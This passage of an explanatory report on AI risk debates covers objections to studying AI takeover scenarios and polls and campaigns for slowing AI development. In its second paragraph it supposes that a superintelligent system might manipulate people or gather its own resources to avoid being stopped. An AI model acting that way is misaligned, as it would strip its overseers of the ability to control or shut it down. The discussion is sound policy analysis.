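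Swoboda and colleagues examine another popular objection, that AI is dangerous only because of human failings such as carelessness and greed, so people should work on those failings instead of studying takeover scenarios. They reply that almost any technological disaster involves some human failing, and that finding out which failings matter most may require studying those scenarios.

The other objection is that humanity will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI system, starting with the choice not to build it. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on an all-powerful doomsday computer was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could stop a superintelligent system once it exists, because it might manipulate them or find its own resources. Earlier chances are more promising, but someone has to act on them, as OpenAI did when it shelved a model even though no law required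 it to.

### What the public wants

Polls suggest that most Americans would accept slower progress in AI for the sake of safety. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred developing it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Because the question mentioned data security, some of the 80% may have been thinking about their personal information. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn and found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute wants a ban on developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, so its poll deserves more caution than Gallup's.

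Pressure for a slowdown has become more organised since then. In September 2026, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, signed a letter expressing "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development, and almost 200 researchers had signed within a day (Times Higher Education, *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’*, 2026). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

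People can support slowing AI without accepting the field's reasons for it. *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), a set of surveys published by Anthropic, found that 91% of the company's responding staff but only 39% of American adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Many people who want AI to slow down may therefore be thinking of jobs, privacy or false information, the immediate harms that worried participants most in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. A government that slowed AI to please these voters would be doing what many existential risk researchers recommend, but the researchers might have had little influence on the decision.
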